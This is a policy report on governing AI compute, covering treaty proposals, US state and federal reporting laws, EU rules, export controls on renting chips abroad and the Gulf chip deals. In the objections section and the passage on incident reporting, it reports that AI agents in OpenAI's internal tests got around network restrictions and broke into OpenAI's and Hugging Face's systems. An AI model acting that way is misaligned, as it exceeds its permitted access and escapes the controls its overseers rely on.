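The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a much stricter approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move them into monitored facilities. No one could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents anywhere else (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, because nobody yet has a tamper-resistant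 device that can verify their use remotely.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit on chips would help enforce these thresholds. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so someone with a single legal cluster could hardly break the ban quickly or by accident. But the same cluster would pass 10^22 in about 18 days, so the coalition would still have to rely partly on honesty, informers or intelligence to learn about runs in the middle range.

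If consolidation worked, there would be no unmonitored chips left for anyone to gather. Bringing the hyperscalers' chips under monitoring would be comparatively simple, because much of the work would be sending inspectors to buildings whose owners are already known. Finding everyone else's chips would be much harder. To find them, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity monitoring, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and the work of intelligence agencies.

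Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments would gain powers that they could abuse. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist. Someone can accept the reasoning about concentration without wanting such a drastic treaty, but anyone who wants near-complete coverage will need a way to find fairly small clusters.

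### Objections and replies

The easiest way to oversee a small number of buyers is to ask them what they are doing, but they may not tell the truth, or may not know it. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand how serious it was until an audit in July. If OpenAI had been required to report in June, even an honest report would have been badly incomplete.

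The usual reply is to add audits. Belfield wants auditors to receive continuing usage reports from the largest data centers, and expects inspectors eventually to check those reports on site. Concentration helps because a government can afford to send skilled auditors to seven companies, but probably not to a thousand. Chipmakers' sales records also make it difficult for a big buyer to understate how many chips it has. But those records don't show how the buyer used the chips, so the objection still applies to usage until auditors can check it independently. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that outside evaluators can currently look and warn but can't stop anything.

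Privacy is less of a problem if the duties fall only on very large fleets. Sastry and colleagues count threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the main risks of governing compute. They recommend excluding small-scale computing and periodically reviewing which technologies the rules cover. Having hyperscalers report runs on tens of thousands of chips fits that advice well, but a ban on private clusters of 17 H100s would conflict with it by affecting university groups and small companies.

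Competition between AI companies is harder to deal with. Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose own lab is a rival, so a reporting duty on chip owners would make Google report on a competitor. Google already knows how many chips Anthropic rents and for how long, and passing those numbers to a regulator would do little harm. But if the duty required Google to examine what Anthropic's programs were doing, Anthropic would have good reason to object. Belfield suggests sending anonymized reports to an auditor, which would at least prevent leaks from the regulator's copy.

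Critics also worry that this kind of oversight would protect incumbents. A government used to dealing with five firms may not want to add a sixth, and if new chips require a license, the firms with the largest legal departments will get theirs first. Belfield replies that compute thresholds spare small developers and that compliance would cost a tiny fraction of a frontier training run. That seems right for companies already at the frontier, but it is less reassuring for a newcomer that needs permission before it can buy its first large cluster.

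But oversight would still be easy if the market were somewhat less concentrated. Dealing with 20 owners would be only a little more work than dealing with five, so a government could break up a hyperscaler or subsidize new clouds and still keep track of every owner. Officials who defend the incumbents by saying that five owners are easier to watch are probably using oversight as an excuse.

The argument does not show that the United States could see foreign fleets. The roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies have bought officially could support about 30 runs of 10^26 operations at once, by the same arithmetic as before. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, would add another 20. Some of China's chips are also concentrated at large sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2,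 the world's largest. Since Colossus 2 must have at least as much compute as the Abilene campus, which has about 1 million H100e, the Horinger site probably has more than 70,000 H100e, enough for two such runs.

Defenders of compute-based oversight can answer that Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, so domestic rules would still cover most of the leading developers. They can also treat the rules as a first step toward an agreement with China. The first answer is good enough if the goal is to know what American labs are doing, but not if the goal is to slow them down, because their competitors would keep going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

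## What can governments already require of large chip owners at home?

Governments can already make companies report a good deal about the AI models they train and, in Europe, about the energy their data centers use, but they require very little reporting about the chips. The United States required companies to report large computing clusters for about 15 months, but that requirement ended in January 2025 and Congress has not replaced it.

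### The American duties that ended

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of reports. Anyone training a model using more than 10^26 operations had to describe the training, the security around the weights and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they developed no AI themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a cluster counted as large if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

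At peak 8-bit speed, about 50,500 H100s reach 10^20 operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic it takes about 101,000, so an owner who insisted on the slower figure could have kept 100,000 H100s just under the line. (The order referred to a cluster's theoretical maximum, which favors the faster one.)

This order came closer than any other American rule to the oversight that advocates of concentrated buying want, because it applied to chip owners as well as developers. At the Abilene campus, Oracle would have had to report the chips, and OpenAI the training run. But the penalties were weak. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that punishes willfully withholding information with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

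In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would have told BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months, and then answered its questions. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. BIS does not seem to have revived the proposal, which was meant to carry out the order.

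In January 2024, Commerce also proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule doesn't seem to have become final either, but a future administration could finish it more easily because it rested partly on a January 2021 order that Trump left in place. Even if finished, it would give the government no information about American labs that rent from American clouds.

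*Hardware-Level Governance* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that would have cloud providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, so a provider might set the warning at half that, or 35 million. But a customer who split the work evenly among four providers would use only about 17.5 million at each, and none of them would notice unless they shared records.

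*Hardware-Level Governance* concludes that the 2023 order at least proved such reporting workable. That seems generous, because the order lasted less than 15 months and the paper concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company had reason to lie.

American law still has versions of the duties on security and safety testing that Belfield listed in September 2024. It no longer requires advance notice of training runs or reports on data centers, the two listed duties that depended on compute.

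### What the law requires now

The table lists the main domestic rules as they stood in December 2026, and the most detailed federal bill.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | What they disclose, and to whom | Largest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model developers | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and release reports to the public; incidents and internal-use risk summaries to the state | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
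| New York RAISE Act | Model developers | Same as California | Much the same, plus owners, addresses and contacts to the state | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Model developers | Frontier models, much as in California | Safety framework, outside audit, addresses and contacts | $3 million per violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
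| EU AI Act | Model providers | 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission; compute and energy used in training to the AI Office on request | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data center owners and operators | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Yearly energy and water figures to a European database | Set by each country | In force |
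| FRONTIER Act | Model developers | 10^26 operations; more duties for bigger firms | Incidents, audits, risk summaries and registration to Commerce | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Pending in Congress |

All three state laws apply to companies that train frontier models, so a company that only rents out chips has no obligations under them, however many chips it has. CoreWeave, for example, will not have to file a report under any of them if it trains no frontier model of its own.

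California's law is the only one of the three in force, having taken effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts toward the total. But it doesn't have to tell anyone that the run has begun. When it releases the model, it must publish a report covering details such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include the compute used for training. A company that lets only its own staff use the model never has to publish the report, because the duty applies when it makes the model available to a third party.

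Large developers do have one duty that covers internal use. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Catastrophic risk means roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, in one incident. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule if they notify the Office in writing. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is a little stricter because the state has to agree to the schedule.

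Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Under the laws' narrow definitions, unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems in 2026, California's law would probably have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California can share incident reports with the federal government, but they are exempt from the state's public records law, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm DWT.

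Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run it. Large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must include names, addresses, major owners and contact people, along with "all the information required by the office". That last requirement might allow the office to add a question about chips. Nobody has tested this, and a developer could argue that the legislature meant only corporate details like those listed.

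DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will operate the same models everywhere. Illinois adds outside audits, and *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation, the price of about 96 H100s in 2025. A company that owns millions of these chips would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

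### What Congress might change

No federal statute has displaced these state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so an agency would have to win in court or Congress would have to act.

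Members of Congress have drafted many AI bills. One House proposal would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Another would make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith and colleagues think a federal standard could follow (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

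Six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. In some ways, it goes well beyond the state laws. Any loss of control of a model would be a reportable incident, even if nobody got hurt. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them at least every six months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

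But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not restore compute reporting. Its registration form covers a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not mention chips or data centers. The outside assessors could demand any records they reasonably needed, possibly including records of computing, but they would be assessing how a developer manages risk. No one would compile a national list of large clusters. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even as algorithms improve.

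According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the bill is meant to override the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. If the override also blocked a state from adding compute to the reports it requires, the bill would make chip reporting less likely than it is now.

A Senate bill that expired with the previous U.S. Congress in January 2025 would have regulated data centers directly. It defined a "covered data center" by a computing capacity of 10^20 operations, essentially the same figure as in Biden's order, so drafting a definition doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

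### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union requires companies to disclose more about compute. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training finishes. Providers must also record the compute, training time and energy that went into a model, and give those records to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $12 billion for a company with $400 billion in sales.

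The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is low for a hyperscaler, since a hundred thousand H100s can pass it in about three days. *Hardware-Level Governance* discusses work by Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. A higher threshold would mean fewer notices about models well behind the frontier, but regulators would also miss some capable ones. Both thresholds would miss the model that Ansari (2026) uses as an illustration in *Beyond Training*. It is trained with 10^24 operations but computes heavily each time someone uses it, which lets it match another design that would need 10^26 training operations.

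The Energy Efficiency Directive requires owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report energy use, water use and similar figures by May 15 each year, mostly to a European database that publishes only totals. A site with about 400 H100s would qualify, while Biden's cluster rule began at more than a hundred times that size. The directive reaches many more sites, but companies don't have to report how many AI chips they have or who uses them. A bank files the same form for its data center as an AI lab does.

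British law sets no compute threshold, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, covers data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. The bill is meant to protect data centers from attacks and outages, not to find out what they compute.

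China's generative AI rules require security assessments and filings for some services that companies offer to the public, but exempt models that aren't offered to the public. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law that would use a compute threshold, but such drafts aren't legally binding. Large data centers in China also go through an energy review before construction, as other big industrial projects do.

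### A hyperscaler adds 100,000 chips

Suppose a hyperscaler installs 100,000 H100s in Texas in late 2026. On January 1, 2027, it starts training a model that only its own engineers will use. It runs all the chips for 90 days at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

No AI regulator learns about the chips when they arrive. Under Biden's order, the company would have had to report the site and its capacity of about 2 × 10^20 operations per second. Now its suppliers and the local utility know about the site, but they have no duty to tell anyone who oversees AI.

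The run passes 10^25 operations on January 3. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe or build it into a product there, it should already have notified the Commission, or must do so within days. If the model is purely for internal use, it is less clear whether the company must notify. Ansari cites research finding that the AI Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. One exception is for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps engineers write the code for a search engine may or may not qualify, and the company makes the first judgment itself.

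Around January 30 the run passes 10^26 operations, and the California and New York laws begin to cover the model itself. The company has counted as a frontier developer under both laws since the run began, if not before. It still doesn't have to announce anything. If the company had stopped after four weeks, at about 9.7 × 10^25 operations, and had never intended to go further, neither law would have covered the model.

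Training ends on March 31 at about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, and the engineers start using the model. By about the end of June, the company sends California a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from that use. It also sends one to New York if the model operates partly in the state, for example because some of the engineers work in Manhattan. This is probably the first time an American AI regulator hears of the model, about six months after training began. The company need not mention the 100,000 chips, the Texas site or the size of the run in the summary.

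If the company had built the site in Finland instead, it would report a full year of energy data by May 15, 2028, more than 16 months after the run began. Officials would see IT power of around 125 megawatts and might guess that the building was full of AI chips, but they could not tell from the energy figures that the company had trained a frontier model there.

The result would be worse if the hyperscaler rented the chips to a lab, because the lab would then have all the duties about the model and the hyperscaler would have none. Regulators could still ask the lab for more information, but the law would not require the hyperscaler to provide a report to compare with the lab's answer.

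### Could a government require more?

American courts usually let agencies demand reports from companies. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that such a demand is lawful if the agency has authority to make it, the demand is reasonably specific and the information is relevant. A rule requiring large chip owners to report how many chips they have, and where, would probably meet that standard easily if Congress authorized it.

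Legal authority is the harder part for a president acting alone. Critics of the 2023 order argued that the Defense Production Act exists to secure supplies for national defense, and that a permanent reporting system for AI stretches it too far. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024, which makes that argument more likely to succeed. The next president can also revoke an order in a day, as Trump did with this one. A statute would hold up much better against both a legal challenge and a change of president.

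Know-your-customer rules raise more questions because they involve other people's information. The Supreme Court upheld similar duties for banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, without giving the hotel a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A cloud company's customer list resembles a guest register, so Congress would be wise to give cloud companies a chance to object. Ansari notes that privacy problems grow if monitoring moves from training runs to individual queries.

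The First Amendment may protect companies more when they must publish opinions than when they must report facts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies explain publicly how they handled hate speech and other contested categories of content. AI developers could make a similar argument against having to publish their views on catastrophic risk, although SB 53 concerns safety practices and its reports on internal use are confidential. A confidential count of chips would be easier to defend than any of these disclosures, but legislators have left it out of their requirements.

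Trade secret protections limit how the government may use the information it collects from companies more than they limit what it may ask for. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep the company's trade secrets confidential and then discloses them. The state AI laws already exempt confidential reports from public records requests, and Congress could do the same for reports on the size and location of clusters.

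A law isn't unconstitutional just because it covers only a few firms. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish named people or companies without trial, but a reporting duty is hardly a punishment. In 2018 a federal appeals court even upheld a law that barred agencies from using the software of one named company, Kaspersky, on the ground that the law served to protect government computers. A law with a threshold such as 50,000 H100e would be safer still, because it would name no company and apply to any that crossed the threshold. Courts would look much harder at a duty that officials aimed at a company for criticizing them.

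Federal agencies normally need approval from the White House budget office before they put the same questions to ten or more respondents. An agency could need approval even to survey just the five hyperscalers, because the regulations presume that a survey of most of an industry reaches ten respondents. Approval would take time but would hardly stop an agency with a clear mandate from Congress.

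## How do export rules use large American firms as a trusted channel?

American export rules already regulate abroad much of what Congress has not regulated at home. They let officials decide which companies may receive advanced AI chips, and since November 2026 they have also restricted who may rent large numbers of them. In five countries, the newest rule exempts American companies from a license that everyone else needs, provided the government gets regular reports on the shipments.

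### From restricting countries to choosing buyers

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. A year later it extended the requirement to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, so a Chinese lab could no longer get around the rule by buying the chips through a Malaysian subsidiary.

The subsidiary could still rent the chips. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could legally use thousands of chips in Malaysia or Singapore as long as somebody else owned them.

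In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip exports to most of the world. It relied openly on large, trusted companies. A data center operator from the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal validated end user" status. Once BIS had vetted the operator, it could build in most countries without a license for each shipment. In return, it had to meet security standards, keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and allied countries, and put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American operators also had to keep at least half of their compute at home.

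In a country such as Malaysia, buyers without this status would have shared a national quota of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, apart from small orders. Seven percent of Google's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 350,000 H100e, so a vetted Google could have put about seven times as much compute in Malaysia as all the unvetted buyers sharing the quota.

BIS never enforced the rule. Industry and allied governments protested (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule.

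In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the seller to certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and lets it ship China no more than half as many as it ships to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The seller must also list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

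BIS expected only about 100 more license applications a year, few enough to examine each one closely. The change seems to have had little effect so far, since Nvidia's latest forecast still assumes no data center revenue from China. It also applies only to exports from the United States to China. BIS kept its presumption of denial for a Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a site in Malaysia.

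### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts renting as well as buying. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately and the public comments afterward. Commerce relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice and comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Iran or North Korea. The bureau reviews each application on its merits. Chip sellers and data centers must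 investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

Legally, BIS still regulates the chips, not the rental service. Under American export law, a change in how someone uses a chip abroad can count as a transfer of it. A data center that starts serving a Chinese lab a year after delivery therefore needs a license then, even if its owner had no part in the original sale.

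Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license, until February 17, 2027. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires a license for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS considers chips more likely to be passed on illegally from these countries than from most others, and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. The United Arab Emirates is not on it, because shipments there already needed licenses and the country has its own arrangement with Washington. This country requirement doesn't apply to chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as BIS receives reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas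 data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The table shows how the two requirements combine for a new shipment of chips. A "large Chinese customer" is one that rents more than the rule's limit for a purpose other than recommendation.

| Location and owner of the data center | Customers | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Malaysian company | No Chinese customers | License for the country |
| Malaysia, Malaysian company | A large Chinese customer | License for both the country and the use |
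| Malaysia, American company | No Chinese customers | Monthly report, no license |
| Malaysia, American company | A large Chinese customer | License for the use |
| Japan, Japanese company | A large Chinese customer | License for the use |

So an American cloud company in Malaysia can get chips more easily than its local competitors, but it can't freely rent those chips to a Chinese lab.

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

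The rule defines significant compute as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in American export rules. For a single chip,

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, but the numbers are twice as long, so the result is almost the same. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s, or about 330 of Google's TPUv7s.

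OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 were roughly 2,300 times the limit. A Chinese lab using 758 H100s at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the limit is low enough to stop it from training a frontier model on rented chips. But the lab could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in five months.

An operator can't avoid the limit just by dividing the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule combines "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A site with 400 H100s has a TPP of about 6.3 million, well under the limit. If two such sites are linked, their total is about 12.7 million, and the operator needs a license to rent all the chips to a Chinese company.

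This works well against training, since the chips in a large run have to be networked, but it works less well against running finished models. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and serve its users from all of them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may now train at home and run their models overseas.

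### Reports instead of licenses

BIS excludes American companies from the country requirement, giving up the chance to refuse their shipments in exchange for information about them. The rule's summary mentions no minimum size, so a small American cloud company should qualify on the same terms as Microsoft. But the exclusion most helps companies that build heavily in Southeast Asia or Brazil, such as the hyperscalers. Microsoft could install chips in Malaysia while a local competitor was still waiting for a license decision.

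It makes sense to treat American companies differently because American courts can reach them easily and export law has much heavier penalties than the state AI laws. A civil penalty can be up to twice the value of the transaction, or about $600 million for 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices. A hyperscaler also needs a steady supply of new chips, so it has a lot to lose if BIS stops trusting it.

Still, the new exclusion requires less than the Diffusion Rule, which would have made operators pass a vetting process and limited how much of their compute they could put in any one country. An American headquarters and the reports appear to be enough to qualify for the new exclusion, which is a weak test of whether a company is trustworthy. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of the restricted chips that reach China.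 If they are right, someone in the United States held many of those chips before they reached China.

The value of the reports also depends on who files them. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. If Nvidia ships chips to Microsoft in Malaysia, BIS would get the report from a company other than the user. But if Google sends TPUs from its own stock to its data center in Singapore, Google could be both the exporter and the user, and BIS would have only Google's own report to rely on.

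Even so, BIS should learn every month how many chips Microsoft has received in Malaysia, and no AI regulator learns as much about Microsoft's data centers in Texas.

The exclusion may also make chip ownership more concentrated. Nanos and colleagues say some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. American companies would be convenient buyers, since transfers to them within the five countries require a report but not a license. Officials would then have fewer owners to deal with, partly because the rule had put the other owners at a disadvantage.

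### Is the rule fair, and will it work?

The case for restricting rentals is that restricting sales achieves very little if a Chinese lab that can't buy 10,000 chips for a data center in Malaysia can rent them all from a Malaysian company that can. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with that of physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, makes the same case in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had exploited such loopholes "for years". McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that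 Megaspeed of Singapore is suspected of having sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

Critics reply that much of this business was legal. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the US government chose the system that let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and had good reasons for it. The government can still change its mind, but its earlier choice matters for companies that invested under the old policy. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". BIS had said twice that cloud computing was outside its rules, so punishing companies that believed it would be hard to justify.

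Compliance could also be expensive. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, warned in August that cloud and data center companies in Southeast Asia might face more requirements. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which could leave chips idle. Companies can't avoid the export rules by building the chips into foreign-made servers, because the usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American content doesn't apply.

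The way the government made the rule has also drawn complaints. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they knew of no precedent for this. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS only 29 days to fix any problems before existing data centers need their licenses.

The rule has already had a large effect. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and say banks have paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. These companies acted before BIS had punished anyone. Having few chipmakers helps, because one instruction from Nvidia can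 stop shipments to several countries at once.

The rule may not stop companies that are determined to evade it. A seller needs a license for a data center's Chinese customers only if the seller has "knowledge" of them, and a customer can hide its ownership behind several companies. The rule also exempts recommender systems, but the same chips can run a recommender system one day and train a language model the next, and an operator may have trouble telling which its customer is doing.

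Losing access to new chips would be a very serious penalty for an existing data center whose operator wants to grow, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it needs. BIS can also put pressure on governments by restricting imports from countries that tolerate evasion or by downgrading their status under the export rules. That might work on Malaysia or Singapore, but it would be a heavy response to one dishonest data center.

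Two routes remain largely outside the rule. Smugglers can still take chips into China, and Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there, or about a million GPUs at the power use CoreWeave reported for its 2024 additions. Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Chips that stay in the country are not exports, and Commerce never finished its know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. A Chinese lab therefore now needs US government approval to use 1,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, but not to use them in Texas.

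Even perfect enforcement would not directly make AI development safer, because these rules only control who gets chips. An American lab can use a hyperscaler's chips in Malaysia without testing its models for dangerous abilities, while a more careful Chinese lab would need a license to rent the same chips. The current conditions for the exclusion concern a company's nationality and its suppliers' paperwork, but BIS could in principle offer it only to companies that accept safety audits, much as Belfield proposed for access to new chips.

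## What did the Gulf chip deals demand in return?

The United States' fullest attempt to attach conditions to AI chip exports was in the Gulf. From 2024 onward, it let advanced chips into the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia through a few companies, which had to accept security rules in return. Almost all the known rules were meant to keep China away from the chips. In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the main buyers in the UAE, and most of those rules no longer apply to their purchases.

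### Microsoft's licenses

Much of the caution was about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and a US House committee found that the company had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* describes how G42 tried to reassure Washington by promising to remove Huawei hardware from its systems and giving up its investments in Chinese companies. However, Bloomberg reported that a fund under Sheikh Tahnoon took over those investments.

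In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a private contract, written in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft says the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and know-your-customer checks. It also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

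In September 2024, the Commerce Department approved a license for chips at a Microsoft-run site in the UAE. Nobody published the terms, but Axios learned some of them from unnamed sources. Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under an American arms embargo and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. The restriction covered people physically in China, the Chinese government, and staff of any organization headquartered in China. Microsoft also couldn't let people from the embargoed countries use the chips to train models. Axios didn't report a ban on running finished models for them.

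CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* says this deal inspired the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have offered similar terms to vetted companies almost everywhere.

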